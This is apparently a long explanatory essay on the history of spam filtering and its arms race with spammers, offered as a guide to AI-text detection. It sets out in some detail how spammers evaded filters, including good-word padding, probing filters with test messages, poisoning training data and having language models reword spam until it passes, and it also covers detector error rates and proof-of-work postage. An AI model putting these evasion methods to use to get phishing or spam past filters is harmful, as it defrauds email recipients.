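# What the history of spam and review-fraud arms races predicts about AI-text detection

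## What a detection arms race is and when it counts as settled

In a detection arms race, some people send unwanted material through a shared channel, others try to detect it, and each side changes its methods in response to the other. Email spam is the best-known case. Similar contests have set search engines against website owners who manipulate rankings, websites against programs that pose as human visitors, and review sites against merchants who buy favourable reviews. A newer contest has arisen because teachers, editors and others often want to distinguish human writing from text written by language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The older contests have run for up to thirty years, long enough to show which defences lasted and offer some guide to how the newer one will go.

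A detection arms race involves a sender, a recipient and a defender. The sender wants an item (an email, a review, an essay) to reach the recipient, who wants only some of the items sent. The defender runs a filter, which is any program or person that sorts the items before they reach the recipient. Most senders may be harmless. An attacker is a sender who wants an item to pass for something it isn't.

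*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes the loop from the viewpoint of engineers defending a site that ran 25 billion automated checks a day. An attack spreads unnoticed until the defender detects it and builds a response. The response works for a while, then the attacker notices that the attack is failing and changes it, and the cycle starts over. The paper's example is phishing, the theft of passwords through fake login pages. Phishers used hijacked accounts to send messages with predictable subject lines to hundreds of the owners' friends, and Facebook filtered on the text and the volume. The phishers then broke up the text with punctuation, HTML tags and images. Facebook turned to users' spam reports and the network addresses the messages came from, which forced the phishers to route their messages through botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and proxies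 around the world. That ended this attack, though similar ones kept coming. The engineers put speed ahead of polish, preferring a filter with 2% false alarms today, when an attack has reached 1,000 users, to one with 1% tomorrow, when it has reached 100,000.

### Error rates and what a flag is worth

Most automated filters give each item a score and flag those that score above a threshold. The detection rate is the share of target items (spam, say, or AI-written essays) that the filter flags. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate items that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, because the scores of target and legitimate items overlap.

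Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* (2000), measured this trade-off on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. Their filter learned from sorted examples which words were typical of spam. When it flagged everything it rated more likely spam than not, the best version caught about 83% of the spam, and 99.5% of its flags were right, so it flagged roughly two legitimate messages. When it flagged only what it rated at least 99.9% likely to be spam, it caught 63% and flagged no legitimate messages. A better filter can improve both figures at once, but no filter can separate the two kinds of item where they really do look alike. For AI text, this limit has a mathematical treatment of its own.

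With commercial detectors, the same choice can be hidden in which labels count as a detection. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT's release. Both had very low false positive rates when only a firm "AI" verdict counted. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" and lower-confidence verdicts also counted.

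Neither rate tells the person looking at a flag what they want to know, which is how likely the flag is to be right. That depends also on the base rate, the share of targets among everything the filter checks. Take a detector that catches 90% of targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else, and run it on 10,000 items. If half of them are targets, it flags 4,500 of the 5,000 targets and 50 of the 5,000 other items, so 4,500 flags out of 4,550 are right, or about 99%. If one item in twenty is a target, there are only 500 targets to catch and 9,500 other items to get wrong. The detector flags 450 of the former and 95 of the latter, and now about 83% of its flags are right. The detector is exactly the same. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f*:

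share of flags that are right = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

| Base rate | Targets flagged | Other items flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |
| 1 in 20 | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 100 | 8% |

When targets are rare, the share of flags that are right depends mainly on the false positive rate. At a base rate of 1 in 100, catching every target would raise that share (the last column) only from 48% to 50%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 65%. Axelsson (1999) made this point about programs that watch computer networks for intruders, and estimated that they would need a false alarm rate of around 1 in 100,000. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives a classroom example with a weaker detector that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of the essays come from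 AI, a flag is right about 16% of the time.

A large mail provider can estimate its base rate of spam from users' reports, but a teacher usually has no way to know what share of a class used a chatbot. The teacher therefore can't tell how likely a flagged essay is to be AI-written, even if the detector displays a percentage.

How many wrong flags are tolerable depends on what happens to the flagged item. For an email filter that deletes what it flags, Androutsopoulos and colleagues followed earlier work in treating one lost legitimate message as being as bad as 999 spam messages let through. For a filter that instead returns the message and asks the sender to resend it to a private address, they thought a weight of 9 was reasonable. A filter should flag a message only if the probability of spam exceeds *w*/(1 + *w*), where *w* is the weight. This threshold is 99.9% for a weight of 999 and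 90% for a weight of 9. Their filter was clearly worth having at a weight of 9. At 999 it beat having no filter in only one configuration, and they judged it unsafe to use. A junk folder also reduces the harm of a wrong flag, because the recipient can look inside and rescue a message in seconds.

A student accused of cheating has no such protection. In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-semester student at Adelphi University in New York State, handed in a history paper that Turnitin's detector rated 100% AI-generated. His professor, who also relied on his own reading of the paper, gave it a zero and reported him. Newsday reports that Newby was ordered to attend a plagiarism workshop, that a second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion, and that his family's legal costs reached six figures. Two other detectors had classified the paper as human-written. In January 2026 a judge ordered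 the university to clear his record and called its finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason". *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) describes a case with less at stake, in which a Houston student had to appeal to overturn an F. A 1% false positive rate is a nuisance when the errors end up in a junk folder, but at a university that checks 50,000 honest essays a year, it puts 500 of them under suspicion.

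### What the attacker needs

Someone who sends spam for money needs the attempts to pay on average. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, states the condition as expected gain greater than cost, with the failures counted in along with the successes. Split into its parts, it is

*p* × *V* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, *V* is what a success is worth and *c* is the cost of one attempt. Suppose a spammer makes $30 on a sale and one message in a million leads to a sale. Each message is then worth 0.003 cents, and the business fails if sending costs more than that. A filter that stops nine messages in ten cuts the figure to 0.0003 cents. If sending costs less even than that, spam still pays, and the spammer may simply send ten times as much.

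Better content detection lowers *p*. Under the inequality, a defender can also stop an attacker by raising *c*, for instance by charging for each message, by lowering *V*, so that getting through earns less, or by lowering *p* with evidence other than content, such as who is sending and how. Stolen bank passwords show how much *V* matters. Banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them, so a thief needs a go-between who will pass the money on in a form that nobody can recover. Herley argues that the supply of go-betweens limits the trade, and that this is why stolen passwords are cheap. Measured profits from spam were also small.

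This reasoning applies better to people who work at scale than to a student with one essay due. The student may have a high chance of success, stands to gain a grade, and needs only a few minutes to have a chatbot rephrase its own draft. The main deterrent is the penalty for getting caught. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) includes such a penalty, which applies only if the attacker is detected, and interprets it as the loss of future opportunities. That loss is close to zero for a spammer who can open another account in a minute, but a student can't start again under a new name.

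### Kinds of defence

Content detection classifies an item from the item itself, as when a mail filter junks a message because it mentions cheap pills. This was always an indirect way to detect spam. Androutsopoulos and colleagues remarked that a message is spam because it was mass-mailed blindly, whatever its content, and that word-based filters work only because spammers happen to write in a recognisable genre.

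Behavioural signals are evidence about how an item arrived, such as 40 five-star reviews of one restaurant posted within an hour, all from accounts opened that morning. Economic friction makes each attempt cost more or earn less, as postage does for paper junk mail. Identity binding ties an act to an identity that is scarce or accountable, as a number plate ties a speeding car to its owner. Facebook's rule of one account per person is an online example. Provenance is a record of where an item came from, attached to the item or kept by its maker, like a postmark or the edit history of a shared document. Schnell points out that a valid signature on such a record does not show that the recorded history is true or complete.

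These defences differ in how much work they make for the attacker. Stein and colleagues recommended considering that work as well as accuracy when choosing evidence. Rewording a message takes almost no effort or money, but sending it from thousands of unrelated network addresses takes money and organisation.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The soup was too", the token "hot" might get 40%, "salty" 25%, and thousands of others a tiny share each. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Because the draw is random, the same request can produce a different text each time, and a content detector has only the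 tokens that were drawn to work from. A text watermark is a kind of provenance carried in the text itself. The provider uses a secret key to adjust the probabilities so that the chosen tokens form a pattern that anyone with the key can look for later.

### The contest as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) was the first systematic attempt to model this contest mathematically, as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The defender chooses a rule for sorting messages and tries to maximise the credit for correct decisions, minus the penalties for mistakes and the cost of gathering evidence. The spammer chooses how to alter messages and tries to maximise the gain from spam that gets through, minus the cost of the alterations.

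The game starts with a naive Bayes filter, the standard spam filter of the time. It gives each word a weight based on how much more often the word appears in spam than in legitimate mail, then adds up the weights. The spammer knows the weights and finds the cheapest set of changes that would bring a message's total below the threshold, but makes them only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth. The defender knows the spammer will do this. For each innocent-looking message, the defender therefore works out which spam messages the cheapest changes would have turned into it, and counts their probability as evidence for flagging it.

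The experiments used the same linguistics-list messages as before. When flagging a legitimate message counted as ten times worse than missing spam, the plain filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages. Once the spammer could add up to 20 harmless words to each message, it missed all of them. A filter designed to anticipate those additions missed 93 and flagged no legitimate mail. Synonyms were harder to counter. When the spammer swapped words for near-equivalents, the plain filter missed 408 messages and the one designed to anticipate the swaps missed 164. These are large recoveries, but they depend on the defender knowing exactly what the spammer will do.

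Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game over repeated rounds, and in the word-adding version the two sides never reached an equilibrium. The spammer filled one round's spam with harmless words, so the retrained filter counted those words against a message. The spammer then dropped them, they looked harmless again, and the filter's performance swung back and forth between two levels.

The model leaves out a good deal, much of which its makers list. It assumes that each side fully knows the other's costs and methods. Lowd and Meek called this assumption unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* (2005) and instead studied how an attacker might reverse-engineer a filter. The model also has only one spammer, whom detection never deters. In the experiments the spammer can change only the wording, so accounts, sending addresses and volume are left out, and the defender cannot raise the price of a message.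 These omissions include most defences other than content detection.

The model still holds within its limits. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI-text detectors, which stay fixed between retrainings while a user can keep editing a text until it gets the verdict they want. In its experiments, detectors could separate human from AI text almost perfectly, even one sentence at a time, as long as they had been trained on the same kind of text they were tested on. This suggests that much of the difficulty is in keeping detectors up to date with the text they face.

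### Three tests

Researchers in this field tend to assume that such contests don't end. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) has the reactive cycle continuing "in perpetuity". If "settled" meant that attackers had given up, probably nothing would qualify. But people can stop worrying about a contest long before the attackers stop trying, so a more useful standard looks at what the contest does to users and what it costs the defender. Call a contest settled if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

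1. Is the harm to users low and steady? Harm includes the legitimate items they lose as well as the bad ones that reach them.
2. Do the error rates hold over years at steady cost? One good result on one test set can't answer this, and neither can a flat error rate that takes a bigger team every year to maintain.
3. Do they hold without the defender changing what is measured?

The third question is the easiest to overlook. Facebook's engineers beat the phishing attack by looking at network addresses and user reports, because text patterns alone were no longer enough. A user would have noticed only that the bad messages stopped, and might well have concluded that software could now recognise a phishing message from its text. Defenders can make this switch only if they have other kinds of evidence, and a teacher with only a finished essay has none unless, as Schnell suggests, someone keeps drafts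 and notes while the student writes or questions the student afterwards.

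## Email spam filters, 1994 to 2026

In 1978 a marketing representative at Digital Equipment Corporation sent an advertisement for a new computer to about 400 people on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. Rounthwaite, Heckerman and Goodman (2005) call it the first spam email. Spam stayed rare until the mid-1990s. In April 1994 two Arizona lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, advertised their help with the US green card lottery in thousands of discussion groups on Usenet, a network of public message boards. Readers were furious, but the posting had cost the couple very little, and other advertisers soon did the same by email. By 1998 about a tenth of all email was spam.

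The earliest defences were blocklists (lists of sending computers whose mail a server refuses) and rules written by hand, such as one that junks any message whose subject line is all capitals and ends in eight exclamation marks. Such rules worked well at first. Graham (2002), a programmer, reported in *A Plan for Spam* that searching for the word "click" would catch 79.7% of the spam he had collected, with a false positive rate of 1.2%. But over about six months of writing such rules, he found that the last few per cent of spam was very hard to catch and that stricter rules flagged more legitimate mail.

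### Counting words

In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) described an alternative to handwritten rules, a program that learned to identify junk from mail a user had already sorted. They objected to handwritten rules partly because a rule usually gives a yes or no with no degree of confidence, which leaves no threshold to adjust.

Their method was naive Bayes, the word-weighting approach that Dalvi and colleagues later used in their game. Bayes' theorem converts the counts of a word in spam and in legitimate mail into the probability that a message containing it is spam. With many words there is a difficulty, because probably no earlier message contained exactly the same combination. The "naive" step is to treat the words as independent pieces of evidence, so that the program can multiply their effects:

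odds of spam = (share of mail that is spam / share that is legitimate) × the product, over all the words, of P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)

Here P(word | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the word. The independence assumption is false, because words like "credit" and "card" often appear together. Sahami and colleagues did not trust the resulting probabilities, but they found that flagging only messages rated more than 99.9% likely to be spam worked reasonably well.

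They tested the filter on 251 messages that had arrived after the ones it learned from. Using words alone, it caught 94.3% of the junk, and 97.1% of the messages it flagged were junk. Adding 35 hand-picked phrases such as "only $" barely helped. Then they added about 20 clues, mostly unrelated to wording, such as the type of domain the sender used, whether the message came through a mailing list and when it arrived (most junk came at night). The filter then caught 98.3% of the junk, and every message it flagged was junk. Most of these clues came from one short brainstorming meeting. So looking beyond the words was useful from the start. The filter as a whole did worse in a one-week live trial, catching 36 of the 45 junk messages that a user received and flagging three legitimate ones.

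Graham's filter, which made the approach popular among programmers, started from about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages. It gave each word a spam probability

*q* = (*s*/*S*) / (*s*/*S* + 2*h*/*H*)

where the word occurs *s* times in *S* spam messages and *h* times in *H* legitimate ones. The 2 counts every legitimate use double, to reduce false positives. A word that occurs 200 times in 4,000 spam messages and 10 times in 4,000 legitimate ones gets 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.005), or 0.91. Graham kept all the values between 0.01 and 0.99. For each new message, the filter picked the fifteen words whose values were furthest from 0.5 and combined them:

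probability of spam = *q*₁*q*₂…*q*ₙ / (*q*₁*q*₂…*q*ₙ + (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)…(1 − *q*ₙ))

Anything above 0.9 counted as spam.

An example message contains four telling words, whose spam probabilities come from Graham's own mail: "promotion" (0.99), "investment" (0.857), "sorry" (0.082) and "shortest" (0.047). Multiplying them gives 0.00327, and multiplying their complements (0.01, 0.143, 0.918 and 0.953) gives 0.00125. The combined probability is 0.00327 / (0.00327 + 0.00125), or 72%, so the message reaches the inbox. Adding "madam" (0.99) raises the probability to 99.6%, and the filter junks the message. Also adding "describe" (0.01), a word that had never occurred in Graham's spam, returns the probability to 72% because the two extra words cancel each other out.

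Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate mail. In a follow-up essay, *Better Bayesian Filtering*, he put the false positive rate below 0.03% and compared his results with those of a 1998 filter by Pantel and Lin, which had caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives. But his figures came from his own mail, and in his *Plan for Spam FAQ* he could cite only one other case with similar results. His mail was also unusually easy to filter because much of it mentioned the programming language Lisp, which no spammer ever did. Graham therefore wanted every user to train a personal filter, so that spammers would have no single filter to practise on.

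Graham argued for content detection because spammers could get round any other barrier but always had to deliver their message. To pass the filter, a message would have to look like the recipient's ordinary mail, which would leave room for little more than a bland sentence and a link, and few people would respond to that. Sending a million messages cost about $200 at the time and drew at most 15 responses. Graham hoped that good enough filters would make spam unprofitable and the spammers would give up. In 2004, Bill Gates forecast that spam would end within two years.

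### How spammers replied

Spammers' simplest reply was to misspell the incriminating words. Graham had expected this and wasn't worried. Legitimate senders never use the odd spellings, so a retrained filter treats them as even stronger evidence of spam than the words themselves. Other disguises relied on HTML, the code that formats web pages and many emails. A spammer could write the letters of "free" as numerical codes, or split the word with an invisible comment, and the reader would still see "free". In 2003 about 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, used the letter codes. Almost nobody encodes ordinary letters that way, so the codes were easy to spot. Once filters began to look for them, their share fell to zero within a year. The splitting trick had more variants, some hard to detect, and its share rose from 7% to 15% over the same period.

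Padding a message with innocent words was harder to deal with. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), measured how many words it took, using two filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers had already tried them. Words common in English worked, but it usually took around a thousand or more to get half of the blocked spam through. The best choice was words common in news articles or ordinary writing but rare in spam, which anyone could find by comparing public collections of text. With the right collection, 112 of these words got half of the blocked spam past the naive Bayes filter, and 149 got half past the more accurate maximum entropy filter.

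An attacker who could send test messages and see which ones arrived needed far fewer words:

| Attacker's method | Words to pass naive Bayes (test messages sent) | Words to pass maximum entropy (test messages sent) |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the filter | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Quick search for good words | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Thorough search for the best words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

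The filter that made fewer mistakes on ordinary mail was easier to fool once the attacker could send it test messages, because it relied heavily on a few words that strongly indicated legitimate mail, and testing revealed which ones. Sixty thousand test messages is a small number for someone about to send ten million.

The only effective remedy Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining. When spammers could add up to 100 good words per message, naive Bayes blocked 63% to 87% less spam than before, and the maximum entropy filter blocked almost none. Retraining on examples of the attack returned both filters to roughly their original performance, but the experiment ended before the spammers could look for new words. In practice, the result depends on whether filters adapt faster than spammers, and Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" filters would.

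Spammers also moved their text into pictures, where a word filter could not read it. Software for reading text in images was too slow to run on every email. Providers blocked images that loaded from the web, so spammers embedded them in the message. Providers then matched incoming pictures against known ones, and spammers altered each copy slightly or cut the picture into pieces that reassembled on screen. They also varied the text of each email slightly to defeat systems that looked for copies of known spam. Princeton CITP's *Spam is Back*, a blog post from about late 2006, describes the effect. Spam volume had roughly doubled in the six months since a venture capitalist declared spam a solved problem, and administrators were scrambling to buy more filtering capacity.

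By about 2008, messages with a line of teaser text and a link had largely replaced image spam, according to InformationWeek's *Our Take*. Graham had more or less predicted this kind of message in 2002, and spammers evidently still found it worth sending.

### From words to senders

Microsoft's first filter learned from mail that 20 users had sorted by hand, and the company then left it unchanged for many months. By 2007 Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message as spam or legitimate, and could build a new filter from over a million messages in about an hour. It needed to rebuild filters quickly because those trained on recent spam did much better than those trained on mail even a few weeks old. Spammers got around some techniques within a week of deployment, even though those techniques had worked well on years of stored messages.

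Learning from incoming mail also created a risk, because attackers send some of that mail. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of a filter's training messages could make it unusable. The attacker fills spam with ordinary vocabulary, and the retrained filter then junks legitimate mail that uses the same words.

Providers therefore relied more and more on evidence that was hard to fake. The most useful was the network address of the sending computer, because a server could look up how much mail had come from it before and how many recipients had complained. Spammers responded by sending tens of millions of messages from one address in the hour or so before blocklists listed it, and by renting hijacked home computers, which at least one supplier offered for about $3 a month each. Sender authentication later let a receiving server check which domain a message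 came from, so providers could track the records of domains as well as addresses.

Spammers can't easily avoid sending in bulk. At Graham's best rate of 15 responses per million, a spammer who wants 150 responses has to send ten million messages. Even if each message looks harmless, ten million of them look suspicious when they come from computers that sent no mail the week before, especially if some reach trap accounts that providers have set up and never used. *Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008) includes delivery to a large number of recipients in its definition of spam, and this is the part spammers find hardest to hide.

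Only a large provider can detect that pattern. If a campaign reaches thousands of Gmail accounts in its first few minutes, reports from the first users can protect everyone else. A personal filter of the kind Graham recommended has only one copy of the message to work from. It is harder for spammers to test against, though, whereas they could open Hotmail accounts and keep sending test messages until they understood the filter. Even so, pooling data seems to have helped more than keeping filters hard to test.

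By 2007 spam made up as much as 80% of email, but little of it reached users, and for most of them it had become a stable, tolerable annoyance. Researchers couldn't tell whether spam was getting harder to catch or spammers were just rotating through old tricks. Taylor and Fingal (2007), in *The War Against Spam*, described Google's filtering as a success for machine learning. Their evidence for a low false positive rate was that users rarely felt the need to check their spam folders. This is weak evidence because, as Graham had pointed out, users are less likely to look at what a filter caught as the filter improves, so they take longer to find a legitimate message it caught by mistake.

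### Spam's share of email, and what block rates leave out

Spam's share of email rose from about 10% in 1998 to more than two thirds in 2005, according to Rounthwaite and colleagues. Rankin's *Are The Spammers Winning?* reports that the security firm Postini put it at 91% in November 2006. SQ Magazine gives 46.8% for December 2024. The share has probably fallen since 2006, but the size of the fall is uncertain, partly because the figures come from different sources. A firm that counts only the mail its servers accept will get a lower share than one that also counts refused connections.

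The block rate Google publishes for Gmail has hardly changed. ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning* dates from around 2017. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* gave the same figure for spam, phishing and malware together in December 2024, and so does the company's current product page, *Email that keeps your private information safe*. The page adds that Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute, or about 14 billion a day. If that is 99.9% of all spam sent to Gmail, about 14 million a day get through to more than 2.5 billion users, or about one per user every six months. Many users would probably say they see more, but much depends on what Google counts as spam, which may not include unwanted newsletters.

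The 99.9% figure is also hard to reconcile with another of Google's claims. 9to5Google's *Gmail’s latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024) reports that a new language model helped Gmail block 20% more spam than before. A filter that already blocks 99.9% of spam cannot block 20% more of the same mail, so the two percentages must measure different things.

Independent tests support very high catch rates for some products. In September 2026, *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) found that Bitdefender's commercial filter caught 99.994% of the spam and flagged no legitimate mail. But vendors choose whether to publish their results, and they kept the results for half of the tested products private. The published results did not include Gmail.

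A block rate also doesn't count the legitimate mail that a filter sends to spam. Validity, a company that tracks delivery for commercial senders, found that the share of tracked mail reaching Gmail inboxes fell from 90.97% in the first quarter of 2026 to 81.57% in the third (Alaa, *Gmail Inbox Placement Fell 9.4 Points in 2026, Validity Says*). Many recipients may not have wanted some of that mail, so the drop doesn't measure false positives. But it shows that inbox placement can fall by 9.4 points while the advertised block rate stays the same.

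Judging senders by their record is hardest on those without one. A new mail server has no reputation and may inherit an IP address that a spammer used. The easiest solution is to send through a large company that the filters already trust. Large providers then handle even more of the world's mail and get even better data, while small providers have less of both. Block rates don't measure these effects either.

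### What language models changed

By April 2025, AI was writing an estimated 51% of the spam that the security firm Barracuda caught, and 14% of the business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to get a payment. The estimates come from *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), which describes Barracuda's work with Columbia University and the University of Chicago on unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025.

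These shares come from AI-text detectors, so they are only as accurate as the detectors. To measure the detectors' error rate on this kind of email, the study treated everything sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as human-written and counted any of those emails that were flagged as false positives. If a detector flags 1% of the older spam and 51% of the new, false positives can't explain much of the rise unless human spammers changed their style in the meantime. The method is therefore good for estimating the overall share, but it can't prove that AI wrote any particular email. The sample also includes only emails that Barracuda detected, so the share among undetected spam could be higher or lower.

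Spammers seem to use AI mainly to polish their English and to produce many versions of one message. The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes than human-written ones, but put the same pressure on the reader. Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia researchers, told Shein (2025, *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*) that AI's 51% share of spam was no cause for worry as long as AI-written spam remained text-based.

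There is more reason to worry about filters that look mostly at words. In one experiment, a language model reworded spam, and SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, let up to 73.7% of it through. Swapping words using a dictionary had worked at most 0.4% of the time. The rewording cost 0.17 cents per email, or $1,700 per million, more than eight times what Graham's spammers paid to send a million. A spammer can spread that cost by sending each version to thousands of people, but identical copies are easier to match. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* that by late 2026 criminals could buy a kit that automatically rewrites blocked emails until they pass.

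It is less clear whether more spam now reaches people. Google says users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. *Gmail bloquea 100 millones de intentos de phishing diarios* (Ramírez, 2026) reports that Gmail blocks 100 million phishing attempts a day, but that figure doesn't show how many it misses. Researchers at Teesside University got much worse results when they sent 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4 to the big providers. Gmail let 86% through and Outlook 96%. Yahoo blocked 90%, but it also junked 58% to 66% of the legitimate AI-written emails in the same test. The researchers concluded that most filters prioritize avoiding false positives over security. The size of the test may also matter, because 63 messages don't look like a bulk campaign and give a filter that relies on volume and complaints little evidence.

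The more serious risk from language models is that they could make bulk sending unnecessary. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), emails that AI wrote for individual targets without human help got 54% of recipients to click, the same as emails by human experts. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* tested 7,700 people and found that personalised emails had nearly triple the click rate of generic ones, at minimal extra cost. A click is worth less than a sale, so neither result compares directly with Graham's 15 responses per million. Still, an attacker who can fool even one recipient in a hundred doesn't need to send ten million messages, and bulk sending was the feature that made spam easiest to catch. The 14% figure for business email compromise suggests that this shift had not gone far by early 2025.

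Defenders have the same models. In the spear-phishing study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by then an old model, classified 381 emails with 97.25% accuracy and no false positives. Cloudflare uses language models to look for kinds of phishing that its filters miss, so it doesn't have to wait for users to complain.

### Has filtering settled?

Email filtering comes closest to passing the first of the three tests for a settled contest, which is low and steady harm to users. Bulk spam has been a minor nuisance for most people since about 2007, but targeted fraud is more serious. There is too little public data on legitimate mail wrongly marked as spam to tell whether that harm is low or steady.

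Spam filters' advertised catch rates have held up well, but maintaining them has taken more and more work. Microsoft once had 20 people sorting their mail and later had 100,000 volunteers a day. Gmail's new language model reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than Google's systems did before.

Email filtering clearly fails the third test, which requires that what the defender measures stay the same. Graham's filter read the technical headers as well as the text, but it treated them as more words to count. Large providers later tracked the history of sending addresses, the volume of mail and complaints from other users, and even that isn't always enough. One email that got past many filters in Răileanu and Luca's 2026 test was a plain German payment reminder with no attachment, sent through Amazon's mail service from a domain that passed authentication. The only thing wrong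 with it was where its link led, a page that checked each visitor's browser and time zone before sending them on.

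## Charging, blocking and authenticating email senders, 1992 to 2026

A filter lowers the chance that a spam message succeeds, but sending one still costs almost nothing. Engineers, researchers and legislators have also tried to charge senders for every message, stop spammers from collecting money from sales, or make mail traceable to a sender with a reputation to protect.

### Postage paid in computer time

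The idea of requiring computation from email senders came from two IBM researchers, one of whom had returned from a short holiday to find 241 messages waiting. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, first presented in 1992, Dwork and Naor (1993) rejected ordinary postage because a note between friends shouldn't cost as much as a stamp. They proposed that the sender's computer solve a puzzle for each message. The puzzle might take ten seconds to solve and a hundredth of a second to check. Someone writing to a friend would hardly notice the delay, but sending a million messages would take about 116 days of computing.

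One of their puzzles was to find a square root modulo a prime, meaning a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by that prime. If the prime is 23 and the remainder is 2, then 5 is a solution, because 5 squared is 25, which is 23 plus 2. For a prime of the size they suggested, finding a solution takes about a thousand multiplications, while checking it takes one. The puzzle depended on the message, the time and the recipient's address, so nobody could reuse a solution for a second recipient.

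Dwork and Naor also saw that some bulk mail is welcome. Recipients could keep a list of correspondents who didn't have to solve the puzzles, and a central authority would hold a secret shortcut to the puzzles and, for a fee, use it for approved mailings.

Adam Back came up with a similar scheme independently in 1997. His system, which Back (2002), in *Hashcash*, later described in full, needs no central authority. It uses a hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a fixed-length string of bits that looks random. The sender has to find a text, called a stamp, whose hash starts with a set number of zeros, and the only known way is trial and error. Debian's *HASHCASH(1)*, the manual for the software, includes this stamp:

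`1:24:040806:foo::511801694b4cd6b0:1e7297a`

The first field is the version number, and the second is the number of zero bits required. The next two are the date (6 August 2004) and the recipient's address (here the placeholder "foo"). The long random string keeps two senders from producing the same stamp, and the last field is a counter. The sender's computer keeps changing the counter and hashing the stamp until the hash starts with 24 zero bits. Each bit has an even chance of being zero, so this takes 2²⁴ attempts on average, or about 17 million. A fast PC of the time needed about 25 seconds. The default of 20 zero bits takes a sixteenth as many attempts.

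The recipient's computer needs only one hash to confirm the zeros. It also checks that the stamp has the right address, is no more than 28 days old and isn't on a list of stamps already used.

### How hard the puzzle would have to be

In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton asked how long the puzzle would have to take. They estimated that about 260 million machines sent 25 billion legitimate emails and 47 billion spam messages a day in mid-2004. About 40% of the legitimate mail came from mailing lists, which they assumed recipients would exempt, so the average machine would have to solve the puzzle for about 60 legitimate emails a day.

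They first considered a spammer who buys computers. Each costs about $1 a day to run, and the spammer might want another $1 a day for labour. Spammers had once charged advertisers as much as 0.1 cents a message, and might do so again if spam became scarce. At that price a computer breaks even by sending 2,000 messages a day, so the puzzle must take at least 43 seconds to prevent a profit.

But spammers could steal computing time by infecting other people's computers. MyDoom, a virus of early 2004, infected an estimated half a million to three million machines. If spammers controlled a million machines, holding spam to 1% of legitimate mail would require limiting each machine to 250 messages a day. Each message would then need a puzzle that takes almost six minutes to solve.

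| | Spammer buys machines | Spammer hijacks a million machines |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit per machine | 2,000 messages | 250 messages |
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Limit compared with average legitimate use | 8 times (allowing for spammers' faster machines) | 4 times |

At 346 seconds a puzzle, the average machine would spend nearly six hours a day solving puzzles for its 60 emails. An online shop that sends 10,000 order confirmations a day would need 40 machines dedicated to the puzzles. Laurie and Clayton checked the limits against the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Between 0.6% and 1.6% of them sent more in a day than the limits allowed. The hourly figures were worse, because a hijacked computer can work all night while many people switch theirs on just before they write. Measured hourly, the stricter limit would have obstructed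 13% of customers. A hijacked machine that only solved puzzles in the background would also be very hard to notice.

Charging senders real money would avoid the problem of stolen computing time, but Laurie and Clayton pointed out in a talk that one cent per email would total $91 billion a year.

Back (2004), in *Re: 3. Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that a sender need only do the work when writing to someone for the first time. Since much email is between people who already know each other, each first message could require a lot of computation. He conceded that online shops, which constantly write to new customers, were a problem for the whole approach. He also expected spam to continue in a more targeted form, since advertisers still send paper junk mail despite the cost of printing and postage. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, answered that such exceptions might change the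 calculations but would add many complications.

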